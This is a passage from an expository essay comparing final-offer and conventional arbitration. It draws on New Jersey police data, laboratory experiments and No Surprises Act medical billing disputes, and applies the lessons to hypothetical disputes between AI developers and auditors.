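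Ashenfelter and Bloom used only the choices in individual final-offer cases to estimate the average raise that arbitrators preferred. Their estimates were 8.5% for 1979 and 8.3% for 1980, which match the average conventional awards in those years. They also tested for bias by allowing for the possibility that arbitrators tolerated a bigger distance from one side's offer than from the other's. They could not reject equal treatment in either year, although the estimate for 1980 leaned toward the unions and was imprecise.

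In 1978, unions that asked for more were more likely to win, which contradicts the idea that arbitrators pick the closer offer. Ashenfelter and Bloom blamed confusion in the law's first year, when employers argued that a cap on municipal spending also limited police raises. That is plausible, but they had no direct evidence for it. Another weakness is that conventional arbitration was used only when the town and the union both agreed to it, in just 20 to 47 cases a year. If those disputes differed from the rest, their awards are an imperfect basis for comparison.

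A win rate also cannot show why unions were cautious. They may have disliked risk, or they may have underestimated what arbitrators would give them. Win rates also depend on skill. Ashenfelter and Dahl, in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, studied the New Jersey system over 18 years and found that parties made less successful offers without expert help. A side also wins more often when its opponent asks for too much, just as it does when its own offers are cautious. Trainor's student paper *Final-Offer Arbitration* recounts that the United States beat Canada in all three tax disputes they took to this kind of arbitration between 2010 and 2012, which experts from both countries attributed to Canada asking for too much.

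Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, estimated how cautious unions would have to be to explain the New Jersey record. They used 586 police and fire cases from 1978 to 1995, of which unions won 63%. In their model, a union indifferent to risk would ask for an 8.7% raise on average and win half the time. The cautious union that fits the data asks for about 8.1% and wins 63% of the time. Its average award is 7.6%, against 7.4% for the risk-indifferent union, partly because the employer offers more in response to the moderate demand. Even so, the cautious union would accept a guaranteed 6.6% raise to avoid the gamble.

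In the example with the cautious auditor, the average award went down. The result differs because Kong and colleagues let the arbitrator learn about the case from the offers, which changes each side's best reply. In both versions, a party's caution wins it more cases but weakens its bargaining position. The estimate of caution is not further evidence that the arbitrators were fair, because the model assumes they were impartial and infers the union's caution from its win rate. When the researchers kept only the cases in which both sides had expert representatives, the estimated risk aversion fell by almost half, so some of the apparent caution may have been inexperience.

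New Jersey made conventional arbitration the default in 1996, partly because people thought final-offer arbitration had favored the unions. Kong and colleagues estimate that final-offer arbitration would have raised the average award by only 0.05 percentage points in the cases that followed, although a simple before-and-after comparison suggests a larger effect. People would misread a public scorecard for AI disputes in the same way. If developers won 70% of the awards, critics would suspect that the arbitrators were captured, but the developers might just have made more careful offers. Checking for bias requires both sides' offers and an independent measure of a reasonable award. The same is true of American medical billing disputes, where health-care providers win most of the awards.

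### Which procedure comes closer to the right answer

Even an impartial arbitrator may make the wrong decision, and final-offer rules can make this more or less likely. They prevent the arbitrator from ordering the award he or she thinks best unless a party has proposed it, but they may also help the arbitrator judge which award is best. A town knows more about its own finances than an outsider does, and an auditor who has tested a model knows more about its flaws. Because exaggerating makes a party more likely to lose under final-offer rules, its offer is a better guide to what it knows.

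Kong and colleagues measured both effects using New Jersey's change of rules. They assumed that each case has an ideal raise, the one that would best serve the public interest as state law defines it. Nobody observes this raise directly, but the arbitrator has one imperfect indication of it, and the town and the union share another. They used the 586 final-offer cases to estimate how good these indications were and how the parties turned theirs into offers. They then simulated how final-offer arbitration would have resolved the 119 cases that arbitrators decided under conventional rules between 1996 and 2000. To compare accuracy, they simulated both procedures, because even the real conventional awards can't be checked against an ideal that nobody observes.

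| | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the offers, in percentage points | 2.48 | 0.92 |
| Average raise awarded | 3.70% | 3.75% |
| Average distance from the ideal raise, in percentage points | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Average squared distance from the ideal raise | 0.06 | 0.21 |

As supporters of final-offer arbitration expected, the parties' positions were less than half as far apart as under conventional arbitration. Their offers also gave the arbitrator much better information. The information from conventional offers was about a third as precise, and the data are even consistent with its being almost worthless. Conventional awards were still closer to the ideal, because the arbitrator, though less informed, could use everything they knew to set the award. On raises of nearly 4%, conventional awards missed the ideal by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.35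 for final-offer awards.

This may not hold in every case. In the researchers' simulations, conventional arbitration tended to do better when the arbitrator already had a good idea of the answer, because the offers added little information. It also tended to do better when everyone was very uncertain, because the final offers were then far apart and the arbitrator had to choose between two bad figures. Final-offer arbitration could do better between these extremes. The first disputes over a new type of AI system would probably be very uncertain, which would favor conventional arbitration. Conventional arbitration would also be favored once regulators had clear standards and a long record of awards, because the arbitrator would need less help from the offers.

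The accuracy estimate depends on the model's assumptions, the most questionable of which is that a conventional arbitrator awards his or her best estimate of the ideal raise. If arbitrators split the difference to keep both sides happy, as Bloom's experiment with New Jersey cases suggested they might, conventional awards could be less accurate than the simulation implies. The model also reduces every dispute to a single number and assumes that the town and the union have the same information. The finding about the gap between offers is more reliable because it comes from comparing simulated final offers with conventional offers that the parties actually made.

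Consistency is separate from accuracy, and the studies disagree about which rule produces more consistent awards. Ashenfelter and Bloom found that final-offer awards varied less than conventional ones in each of the three years they studied. In Kong and colleagues' simulation, final-offer awards varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points against 0.62. The simulation is the better guide to the effect of the rule itself because it applies both rules to the same disputes, whereas Ashenfelter and Bloom compared different disputes under each rule.

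### What it costs to exaggerate

So far, the only drawback of an exaggerated offer has been a lower chance of winning. In practice, a party also has to support its figure with experts, tests and documents, which cost more the further the figure is from the truth. Fluet and Gabuthy built a theoretical model of this expense in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (2014). In it, only the parties know the right answer, and each can claim more than it deserves at a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration.

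The arbitrator in this model is sophisticated and knows how much each side will exaggerate. Under conventional rules, the arbitrator infers the right answer from the two claims and orders exactly that, so the parties waste the money they spend on exaggerating. They can't stop, because an arbitrator who expects exaggeration would discount an honest claim too. Under final-offer rules, the arbitrator also works out the right answer but has to adopt one of the two exaggerated claims, so the award is always wrong by some amount. Total spending on exaggeration is the same as under conventional rules or lower.

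Final-offer rules save the parties more when the cost of exaggeration differs more between them. If g and h are the two sides' costs of exaggeration, total spending is 1/(√g + √h)² under conventional rules and 1/(2(g + h)) under final-offer rules. When g and h are equal, final offers save nothing and still add error. When exaggeration costs one side nine times as much as the other, final offers reduce total spending by 20%, and the saving stays below half however unequal the costs are.

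A developer can usually build a one-sided case more cheaply than an outside auditor, because it has the AI system, the internal test results and plenty of computing power, and can choose which experiments to run. If exaggeration costs the auditor nine times as much, final-offer rules reduce the developer's exaggeration by 60% and increase the auditor's by 20%. The two claims end up equally far from the truth, and the arbitrator picks the auditor's nine times out of ten. This restrains the better-equipped party but also tilts the average award toward the auditor. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how society values accuracy against wasted effort, and the model behind these figures includes no data that could settle that. Fluet and Gabuthy conclude that conventional arbitration is better when accuracy matters a lot or when the parties are about equally able to exaggerate.

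Their result depends heavily on an arbitrator who can detect every exaggeration, which no real arbitrator can do. It also requires both parties to know the right answer. A town and a police union may come close to that after years of bargaining over the same budget, but a developer and an auditor may both be guessing about what a new model could do if misused. If both of their proposals are too lenient, a final-offer arbitrator must still adopt one.

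## Does the prospect of arbitration make the parties settle?

Both forms of arbitration can produce a wrong award, and every hearing costs money, so arbitration works best if the parties settle before a hearing. Whether they can settle depends on the width of the contract zone, the range of settlements that both prefer to arbitration.

Suppose the developer expects an arbitrator to order 10 weeks of restricted release and the auditor expects 14. Fees, staff time and delay cost each side as much as one week would. The developer will accept at most 11 weeks and the auditor at least 13, so no settlement suits both. If arbitration costs each side the equivalent of 3 weeks, the developer will go up to 13 and the auditor down to 11, and any figure from 11 to 13 will do. Bazerman and Farber (1987), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, give the general formula:

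width of the contract zone = sum of the two sides' costs − gap between their expectations

The gap is 4 weeks in both cases. Total costs of 2 weeks are too small to cover it, while total costs of 6 weeks leave a 2-week range in which the parties could settle.

### Optimism, risk and private information

Optimism widens the gap between what the two parties expect from arbitration. Bazerman and Farber cite a 1983 experiment in which negotiators put the chance that the arbitrator would choose their final offer at 68% on average, although exactly half of all final offers win. Two parties this optimistic can easily turn down a settlement that would have left both better off.

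Uncertainty widens the contract zone for parties who dislike risk. Final-offer rules add uncertainty by preventing the arbitrator from compromising, but they also remove the most extreme awards. Bazerman and Farber therefore used their estimates of how arbitrators behave to calculate the contract zone under both rules, assuming that the two sides had identical expectations. When the parties hardly minded risk, the zones were about equally wide. When both sides were moderately risk-averse, the zone was 1.8 percentage points of pay under conventional arbitration and 0.7 under final-offer arbitration.

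The same thing happens in the running example with the cautious auditor from the previous section, a developer that cares only about the average award, and a conventional arbitrator who orders his or her preferred award. The contract zone is about 0.8 weeks wide under either rule. If the auditor is three times as averse to risk, the zone grows to 2.4 weeks under conventional arbitration but only to about 1.4 under final-offer arbitration. A conventional arbitrator might order 3 weeks, which the auditor can't prevent. Under final-offer rules, the auditor can protect itself by demanding only 12.5 weeks, which wins three times out of four.

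Even when a contract zone exists, the parties may miss it because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the developer's internal tests were equally likely to have gone well or badly, and the auditor hasn't seen the results. An arbitrator would see them and order 8 weeks if they were good or 16 if they were bad. If arbitration costs each side the equivalent of one week, a developer with good results will accept up to 9 weeks and one with bad results up to 17. The auditor can demand 9 weeks and always get it. If it demands 17, half the time the developer accepts, and half the time the case goes to arbitration and the auditor ends up with the equivalent of 7 weeks after paying for the hearing. That averages 12 weeks, so the auditor does better by demanding 17. Half the cases therefore go to arbitration, even though any settlement between 7 and 9 weeks would have suited both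 sides in those cases.

### What happened in the laboratory

Experimenters have compared arbitration rules by paying students to bargain and using a computer as the arbitrator. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) drew the arbitrator's preferred awards from the same distribution under every procedure. The students disputed least often when there was no arbitration and they got nothing if they failed to agree. Under conventional arbitration, they disputed less often when the awards varied more, as one would expect of people who dislike risk. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as comparable conventional arbitration. In the final version of the study, published in 1992, its dispute rate was about 10 percentage points higher.

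A design flaw left room for doubt about that gap. In *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, Dickinson (2004) points out that students in the conventional sessions saw 100 of the arbitrator's preferred awards, while those in the final-offer sessions saw pairs of offers and which one had won. The second kind of record hides extreme preferences, which could have made the arbitrator look more predictable and so reduced the contract zone.

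Dickinson gave everyone the same list of 100 preferred awards and added a third procedure, combined arbitration. This hybrid, from Brams and Merrill, switches from final-offer to conventional rules when the arbitrator's preferred award lies outside the two offers. Dickinson had 48 pairs of students at Utah State University divide $2 in each of 20 two-minute rounds. Each pair had five rounds under each of the three procedures and five with no arbitration.

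Combined arbitration produced the most disputes, followed by final-offer arbitration, conventional arbitration and no arbitration. The difference between combined and conventional arbitration was statistically significant, but the difference between final-offer and conventional arbitration was significant in only some versions of the analysis. Contrary to Brams and Merrill's theory, offers were no closer together under combined arbitration than under final-offer arbitration.

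Dickinson explains the ranking by optimism. A party who thinks arbitrators lean its way expects to win, and under final-offer rules the winner gets everything it asked for. But this depends on how far apart the offers are. Suppose the developer in the running example believes that arbitrators prefer 10 weeks on average, when the true figure is 12. It expects 10 weeks under conventional arbitration. Under final-offer arbitration, it expects 8.9 weeks if the offers are 4 and 20, which makes a hearing more attractive, but 10.1 weeks if they are 7 and 17, which does not. The offers in these experiments were on average about 2.5 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to 7 and 17. Combined arbitration would still attract this developer, who would expect 9.6 weeks because a very low award remains possible. Optimism therefore explains the disputes under combined arbitration better than it explains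 the difference between the other two procedures.

Two later experiments gave one player private information. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024), 204 students at the University of Alabama conducted 1,530 negotiations. One player owed the other money, and only the player receiving it knew whether the arbitrator's award would average $1.75 or $3.75. The player who owed the money made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a refusal cost each player 75 cents. In the companion experiment, reported in *Dispute Resolution in the Signaling Model* (Pecorino, Solomon and Van Boening, 2025), the informed player made the demand instead.

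Both experiments also changed the timing of final offers. In most earlier work, the players bargained first and wrote final offers only if the talks failed. In the new version, they submitted final offers first and could still settle afterwards. Dorobiala and colleagues found disputes in 41.3% of negotiations under conventional arbitration. Under final-offer arbitration, the rate was 55.6% when the offers came after bargaining and 36.9% when they came before it. The table shows how many percentage points higher the dispute rate was under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration.

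| Experiment | Final offers after bargaining | Final offers before bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | +10 | Not tested |
| Dickinson (two experiments) | +5 to +7 | Not tested |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | +14 | −4 |
| Pecorino and colleagues | +10 | +6 |

The two results in the last column are so close to zero that neither rule has a clear advantage. Early final offers helped because they revealed information about the case. In the experiment by Dorobiala and colleagues, players with a strong case went to arbitration 54% of the time when final offers came first, compared with about 87% under the other two procedures. When bargaining came first, the uninformed players often misjudged how much they needed to offer, and 35% of their offers were too low for even a player with a weak case to accept.

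All these experiments leave out the chilling effect, because the computer ignored the parties' offers in conventional arbitration. In effect, the experiments compared final-offer arbitration with the closed-offer procedure that Farber proposed. If human arbitrators split the difference, conventional arbitration could produce more disputes than these results suggest.

### The claim that final offers settle more cases

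Practitioners often say that final-offer arbitration encourages settlement better in practice than in laboratory experiments. The dispute-resolution site ADR Times reports in *Final Offer Arbitration* that 89% of cases settle before arbitration under final-offer rules, compared with 75% under conventional rules. It gives no study, place or period for these figures, so they are poor evidence about either rule.

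The academic version of the claim has more support, but less than it seems. In 1987, Bazerman and Farber called it "well known" that final-offer arbitration led to more settlements, and cited five publications. According to Dickinson, three were role-playing experiments that did not control the arbitrators' decisions. A fourth, by Kochan and Baderschneider, examined how police and firefighters resolved deadlocks. The fifth was a 1975 field study by Peter Feuille. Charles Feigenbaum, who also studied field data that year, titled his article "Final Offer Arbitration: Better Theory Than Practice". Dickinson suggests that some of the reported successes came from creative changes to the procedure, not from the final-offer rule itself.

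A comparison of real settlement rates also mixes the effect of the rule with other differences between places. In 1981, ten American states used conventional arbitration for at least some public employees and ten used final-offer arbitration, but nobody assigned the rules at random. States that chose different rules could also differ in their unions, their budgets and the steps they required before arbitration.

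Two examples show how much the setting matters. New York City's impasse panels could write their own terms, yet *Lessons from Interest Arbitration in the Public Sector* counts only 15 awards against 239 negotiated contracts in the first 27 months of the city's binding-arbitration law. About 94% of contracts thus needed no award, more than the 89% claimed for final offers. Massachusetts used final offers for police and firefighters. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Public-Safety Employees* reports that few cases there reached arbitration, but that the law probably led to more impasses, in which the parties gave up negotiating on their own and needed outside help. Whether the law looks like a success therefore depends on whether one counts awards or impasses.

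Final-offer arbitration makes the parties' positions more moderate, as Kong and colleagues estimated for New Jersey. But their data include only cases that ended in an award, so the data cannot show whether more moderate positions lead to more settlements. Dickinson's 2014 review calls the evidence on settlement mixed, and the field evidence gives no good reason to disagree.

### A recommendation before the award

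Another way to encourage settlement is to have a neutral person recommend an outcome while the parties can still negotiate. In labor disputes this is called fact-finding. The recommendation gives the parties an obvious figure to agree on, but it may also reduce their fear of the award. Suppose the arbitrator will give the recommendation 80% of the weight and his or her own preferred award 20%. In the running example, the parties' uncertainty about the award falls from a standard deviation of 4 weeks to 0.8 weeks once they see the recommendation. If the weights are reversed, it falls only to 3.2 weeks.

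Dickinson and Hunnicutt (2005), in *Does Fact-Finding Promote Settlement?*, tested both versions with 52 pairs of students, who bargained in three-minute rounds and received a recommendation halfway through. Both produced fewer disputes than conventional arbitration without a recommendation.

| Outcome | Recommendation weighted 20% | Recommendation weighted 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Settled before the recommendation | 106 rounds | 115 rounds |
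| Settled after it | 77 rounds | 59 rounds |
| Went to an award | 75 rounds | 86 rounds |
| Share that went to an award | 29% | 33% |

The two versions should work about equally well until the recommendation arrives, because the parties face the same overall uncertainty beforehand. The main difference came afterward, when half of the pairs still bargaining settled if the recommendation had little weight, but only 41% did if it nearly fixed the award. In the second case, parties who liked the recommendation had little reason to accept less.

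The average drop in disputes with the heavily weighted recommendation came from pairs that included a woman. All-male pairs disputed about as often as they did with no recommendation, even though nobody knew their partner's sex. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and it could easily be a chance result in a sample of this size, but it is a reason not to rely too much on the benefit of a heavily weighted recommendation.

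A bad recommendation can also produce a bad settlement. When the recommendation was at least one standard deviation from the average award, pairs still settled near it in 11 of 21 cases where it had a weight of 80% and in 9 of 24 where it had a weight of 20%. An expert who recommends 18 weeks for a fairly safe system could therefore do harm even if the arbitrator would mostly have ignored the advice.

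Iowa has combined a fact-finder's recommendation with final offers since 1974. *Decision-Making in Interest Arbitration* describes the sequence as mediation, fact-finding and then final-offer arbitration on each issue. *Decision-making in public-sector interest arbitration* explains that the arbitrator may also adopt the fact-finder's recommendation. If the developer offers 7 weeks, the auditor demands 17 and the fact-finder recommends 12, an arbitrator who thinks 11 is right can choose 12 instead of 7 or 17. Iowa law also requires the parties to try to agree on their own procedure before they start negotiating over pay, when neither side knows exactly which rule will favor it.

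### When the parties show their offers

Under the American Arbitration Association's default final-offer rules, the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing. This leaves them time to settle, as did the better-performing version that Dorobiala and colleagues tested. The parties can agree to exchange offers as late as the start of the hearing, but they then lose the chance to bargain over them.

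Early disclosure may also save money. The University of Arkansas's *Arbitration Disputants Should Share Bids before Decisions on How Much to Invest* reports an experiment by the economists Cary Deck and Amy Farmer in which players could spend money to strengthen their case. Offers were more moderate when both sides saw them before deciding what to spend. The settlement rate was 60% with visible offers and 53% with sealed ones, a difference that may be due to chance. The lesson for a developer and an auditor would be to exchange proposals before paying for another round of experts and tests.

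Appointing the arbitrator earlier could also help the parties settle. Bazerman and Farber note that some parties may keep negotiating until they know who will decide, hoping for a favorable arbitrator, and settle once they find out. In the running example, the developer may hold out for an arbitrator who prefers 8 weeks, then compromise quickly after learning that the appointee has a record of long restricted releases. The appointment removes some uncertainty, which narrows the contract zone for cautious parties, but it can also bring the two sides' optimistic expectations closer together.

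### Relying on arbitration year after year

Labor scholars have long worried about a "narcotic effect," in which parties who use arbitration once keep using it because an award spares them the work and blame of making concessions. Butler and Ehrenberg looked for this effect in 1981 by reanalyzing Kochan and Baderschneider's police and firefighter data. In the early years, parties who had used the procedure were more likely to use it again, but in later years they were less likely to.

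Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, argued that such studies lacked a proper comparison. People who bargain repeatedly learn how their partner behaves, so disputes may decline even without arbitration. The question is whether arbitration slows that learning. Bolton and Katok had 50 pairs of students divide 100 chips in each of 12 rounds, always with the same partner. If they failed to agree, half the pairs got nothing and the other half went to an arbitrator. The arbitrator's awards gave each side 45 chips on average and never more than 50, so agreeing to an equal split was better for both.

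| | Disputes in rounds 1–6 | Disputes in rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Without arbitration | 18% | 7% |
| With arbitration | 37% | 22% |

Disputes fell by 63% without arbitration and by 40% with it. The pairs learned from disputes but hardly at all from settlements. Each dispute reduced the gap between their later proposals by about 9 chips without arbitration, but by only about 2 with it. With arbitration, the parties lost less by failing to agree, so they had less reason to change their behavior. The evidence that arbitration slowed the fall in the overall dispute rate is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant under only two of the three methods Bolton and Katok used.

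Real parties appear to learn under arbitration as well. Bolton and Katok cite a study by Richard Lester, who found that New Jersey police and firefighters increasingly reached agreements without an arbitrator's award between 1978 and 1987. Lester attributed this mainly to the parties' experience with the system and with each other.

### A few developers and overseers who meet repeatedly

People use arbitration more when it costs them less, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to deployment disputes. It appeared in several experiments, and an earlier study of American manufacturing found the same pattern in strikes. But raising the cost of a dispute does not affect both sides equally. In the earlier example, the developer expects 10 weeks and the auditor expects 14. If each would concede 3 weeks to avoid arbitration, they can settle between 11 and 13. If the developer would concede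 5 weeks and the auditor 1, the contract zone is just as wide but runs from 13 to 15. A developer that cannot sell its system while the case is pending will therefore settle on worse terms, even if the arbitrator is fair.

Learning should carry over to AI disputes only in part. A handful of developers will meet the same few regulators and auditors at every major release, often more than once a year, so they will have plenty of chances to settle on shared tests and routine concessions. But a new model may have abilities that make the last agreement a poor guide, whereas a police union bargains over much the same jobs each time. Each side may also refuse a reasonable settlement for fear that the other will demand the same terms next time. The students in these experiments had little reason for this fear, since every round was alike.

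Optimism will probably be a bigger problem than it was in the laboratory. In later experiments, Dickinson gave bargainers similar information about past awards, and the two sides' expectations still differed by about one standard deviation. In the running example that is roughly 4 weeks, the gap between the developer's 10 and the auditor's 14. The first parties to a deployment dispute will have no past awards to consult. A non-binding technical recommendation is therefore worth trying, if it has limited weight in the award and its writer understands the system.

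The ranking of conventional and final-offer arbitration is the least transferable finding, because it depends on when offers are made and assumes that a conventional arbitrator ignores them. Settlement rates alone are not a good reason to prefer either rule. A scheme that uses final offers should have the parties exchange them while they can still negotiate. A scheme that uses conventional arbitration should keep the parties' settlement offers from the arbitrator, because that version performed well in the laboratory.

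## Final-offer arbitration at scale in American medical billing

Since 2022, American insurers and medical providers have taken millions of disputes to final-offer arbitration under the No Surprises Act, whereas the laboratory studies of arbitration rest on a few thousand negotiations between students. Congress passed the law in 2020 for patients who cannot choose their doctor, such as someone who arrives unconscious at an emergency room whose physicians have no contract with the patient's insurer. Before the law, the insurer paid part of the bill, and the doctor could demand the rest from the patient. Now the patient owes only the share that would apply to a doctor in the insurer's network, and the insurer and the provider settle the remainder between themselves. Even critics of the law, who object to the arbitration, agree that it has protected patients.

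### From the bill to the award

The U.S. Code lays down the procedure, and federal regulations count most of the deadlines in business days.

| Step | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | 30 days after the bill | The insurer pays an amount it chooses, or refuses to pay |
| Negotiation | 30 business days | The two sides try to agree on a price |
| Filing | 4 business days after the talks end | Either side can demand arbitration |
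| Choice of arbitrator | 3 business days | The parties pick a certified firm together, or the government picks one |
| Offers | 10 days after the choice | Each side sends the arbitrator one figure |
| Award | 30 business days after the choice | The arbitrator adopts one of the two figures |
| Payment | 30 days after the award | The insurer pays any balance |

The law does not require the two sides to show each other their final offers. They can still settle before the award, but each may be bargaining without knowing what the other has submitted. Judging by Dorobiala and colleagues' experiment, Congress came closer to the less promising order.

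The arbitrator must consider the qualifying payment amount, a benchmark equal to the insurer's median in-network rate for the same service in the same region in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The arbitrator must also consider the provider's training and results, the difficulty of the case, each side's market share, and any rates the two had agreed in the previous four years. The arbitrator may not consider the provider's customary charges, the amount the provider would have billed without the law, or the rates that public programs such as Medicare pay. The statute does not specify how much weight the benchmark should get relative to the other factors.

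Both sides pay the government an administrative fee, and the loser also pays the arbitrator's fee. If they settle after filing, they split that fee. The award is final unless someone misrepresented the facts or a court finds a serious defect such as corruption. For 90 days afterward, the party that filed cannot bring another dispute against the same opponent over the same service.

### Checking the 2025 figures

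The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the system, publishes data on each award. Many of the best-known figures come from *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs...* (2026), an analysis of those data by Georgetown University researchers Hoadley and Watts. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures funded their work.

Parties filed 2,559,375 disputes in 2025, up from 1,463,868 in 2024, according to CMS's *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026). They filed another 1.75 million in the first half of 2026. Hoadley and Watts put the government's original forecast at about 22,000 a year, so the 2025 total was more than 100 times the forecast. Some researchers quote a forecast of 17,000, probably because they leave out air ambulances.

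Hoadley and Watts report that providers won about 85% of the awards in 2025. CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* gives that rate for July to December. The January to June edition gives 88%, so the rate for the full year was about 86%.

The median award was 445% of the benchmark when providers won and 105% when insurers won. *New data, same problem* (Mansell and Gallamore, 2026), an analysis for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, puts the median for all awards at about four times the benchmark. CMS reports that 87% of awards in the second half of the year were above the benchmark. It adds that awards look largest as a percentage of the benchmark for cheap services, where a difference of a few dollars is a large share of the price.

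Hoadley and Watts estimate the total cost for 2025 at $16.6 billion, counting fees, the parties' paperwork, and the amount by which awards exceeded the benchmark.

| Part of the estimate | Amount | How to derive it |
|---|---|---|
| Awards above the benchmark | $12.7 billion | Payouts of about $15 billion, minus $2.3 billion for the same services at the benchmark |
| Fees | $1.8 billion | Total fees since 2022, minus those paid before 2025 |
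| Paperwork | $2.2 billion | 2.56 million disputes at $857 each |

Fierce Healthcare's *New CMS data spotlight continued rise in No Surprises Act disputes* reports the payout figure, which is a *Wall Street Journal* count. The parts add up to $16.7 billion, so the estimate is consistent with the data. About three-quarters of it is money that moved from insurers to providers, which matters to anyone who pays insurance premiums. Running the arbitration accounts for only about $4 billion, or $1,600 per dispute. That amount includes the $857 that the government forecast when it set up the system.

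The estimate also attributes everything above the benchmark to arbitration. Even if the right price were twice the benchmark, the total would fall by only $2.3 billion.

### High offers, heavy filers and weak screening

Insurers and several researchers say that providers have learned to exploit the system. Final-offer arbitration seldom punishes high demands here, though it is meant to. The median winning offer is 105% of the benchmark for insurers and 445% for providers. If a dispute pitted those two offers against each other, the midpoint would be 275%, and the provider should win whenever the arbitrator values the service above that. With offers like these, a provider win rate of 85% would mean that arbitrators value the service above 275% of the benchmark in 85% of cases.

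Demands have kept rising in some specialties. From 2023 to 2025, the median winning provider offer rose from 235% to 315% of the benchmark for emergency care, from 712% to 1,355% for surgery, and from 974% to 2,450% for neurology. Some of the largest multiples come from small bills. Among neurology awards of more than 30 times the benchmark in 2024, the median benchmark was $76, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025). Other awards involve large sums. Mansell and Gallamore cite a report in *The New York Times* that an out-of-network surgical assistant in Texas received $50,456 for a prostate operation for which an in-network surgeon was paid $1,843.

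According to CMS, the ten largest filers accounted for 66% of disputes in the second half of 2025. Mansell and Gallamore attribute 19% of the year's disputes to HaloMD, a company that files on behalf of providers, and 12% to Team Health, a physician group with private-equity backing. Hoadley and Watts give much higher shares, including 30% for Radiology Partners, because they count each service in a batch separately.

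The biggest filers use different strategies. Hoadley, Watts and colleagues found in *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* (2026) that Team Health won 94% of its cases in the first half of 2025, with a median award of 277% of the benchmark. HaloMD won 82% to 87%, with median awards above 800%. The comparison is rough because the two companies handle different mixes of services, but it suggests that asking for three times as much lowers a provider's win rate only slightly.

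Many ineligible cases reach arbitrators. Insurers challenged the eligibility of 42% of disputes in the second half of 2025, and arbitrators rejected 19%, most often because the 90-day wait had not ended or a state law applied. The insurer Anthem claims in a lawsuit that the physician group SCP Health filed 954 disputes in one day, of which 943 were ineligible. Anthem says it still lost 329 of them. No court had ruled on such claims as of March 2026, according to Hoadley and colleagues, and by August the lawsuits against HaloMD had not succeeded.

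### Low benchmarks and offers that do not move

Providers blame the insurers, who they claim calculate artificially low benchmarks, sometimes below what Medicare pays, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Detailed Summary Federal Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Operations Final Rule* (2026). One complaint is about "ghost rates", which are prices in contracts with providers who never perform the service and so have no reason to bargain over them. Providers had some success in court on August 11, 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld parts of a ruling against the government's rules for calculating the benchmark, according to CMS's *Notices* (2026).

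Insurers also make low first payments, with a median of about 90% of the benchmark in late 2025. Providers say that insurers rarely answer their requests to negotiate, while insurers say that providers overwhelm them with requests about ineligible claims. Hospital systems told CMS that the threat of immediate arbitration is often their only leverage.

The insurers' final offers barely move either. In 2024, about 47% were at or below the benchmark, although insurers were losing 85% of cases. A party that loses so often would normally do better by offering more. Insurers may hold firm because providers use past payments to justify their next demand, so a generous offer in one case could cost the insurer in thousands of others. Insurers may also worry that doctors in their networks will ask for the same rate.

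Insurers sometimes make no valid offer. If one side fails to submit an offer or pay its fees, the other wins by default. Defaults made up 17% of awards in the second half of 2025, and providers won 90% of them. But providers also won 84% of contested cases, so defaults explain very little of the imbalance in outcomes.

Mansell and Gallamore describe another defense, from a coalition of the arbitration firms, which argues that high awards reflect a market in which patients cannot choose their physician, and that arbitrators should be cautious about applying an in-network benchmark to out-of-network care. This argument has some support in emergency care, the largest category. A Brookings analysis that Mansell and Gallamore cite found that the average award in 2024 was fairly close to what insurers paid out-of-network emergency doctors before the law. Whether that makes the benchmark too low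 depends on what Congress wanted. The awards look reasonable if it wanted to keep the old prices, but it chose an in-network benchmark and barred arbitrators from considering customary charges, which suggests that it wanted to lower prices.

The defense is weaker elsewhere. Average awards for imaging were 2 to 2.4 times the old out-of-network payments. In surgery the median award was 13 times the benchmark, which flaws in the benchmark are unlikely to explain. Low benchmarks and stubborn insurers are probably much of the reason providers win so often, but the size of the awards is mostly due to providers' high demands.

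State systems show that arbitration can turn out differently. Virginia's system handled 252 cases in the year to May 2025, while providers and insurers took more than 34,000 Virginia disputes to the federal system over about the same period. Providers won 45% of cases in Virginia's system, about 60% in Washington State's, 66% in New Jersey's and 81% in New York's. Anthem attributes Virginia's results to the state's safeguards and official guidance, but the state and federal systems cover different insurance plans, so the rules may not be the only reason.

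### Faults in the design

Under the law, arbitrators earn fees by the case. They received over $1.2 billion in 2025, or about $540 per award, and they often earn nothing for finding a dispute ineligible. According to the College of Radiology, arbitration firms say they spend 50% to 80% of their time on eligibility. An arbitrator therefore has a financial reason to accept a case of doubtful eligibility.

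The same arrangement may reward firms that favor providers, who file 99.9% of disputes and get the first say in choosing the arbitrator. CMS first named the arbitrators in its data for the second half of 2025. In the last quarter, Island Peer Review Organization sided with providers in 99.4% of cases, with a median award of 601% of the benchmark. Medical Evaluators of Texas did so in 54.5%, with a median of 159%. Hoadley and Watts found that the firms with the highest provider win rates and awards also had the most cases. This would be expected if providers seek out arbitrators who favor them, but it does not prove that they do, because the firms did not receive random samples of disputes.

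Awards also do little to settle later disputes. Each one binds only the two parties, and the next bill for the same service can go to a different arbitrator, who may choose the other side's figure. Congress intended the 90-day wait to give the parties time to use an award as a guide for similar claims. CMS told Congress that it is unclear whether this works, and that about 11% of disputes are filed after such a wait. The public data include the offers and results but not the arbitrators' reasoning, so providers and insurers can't learn from them why an offer won.

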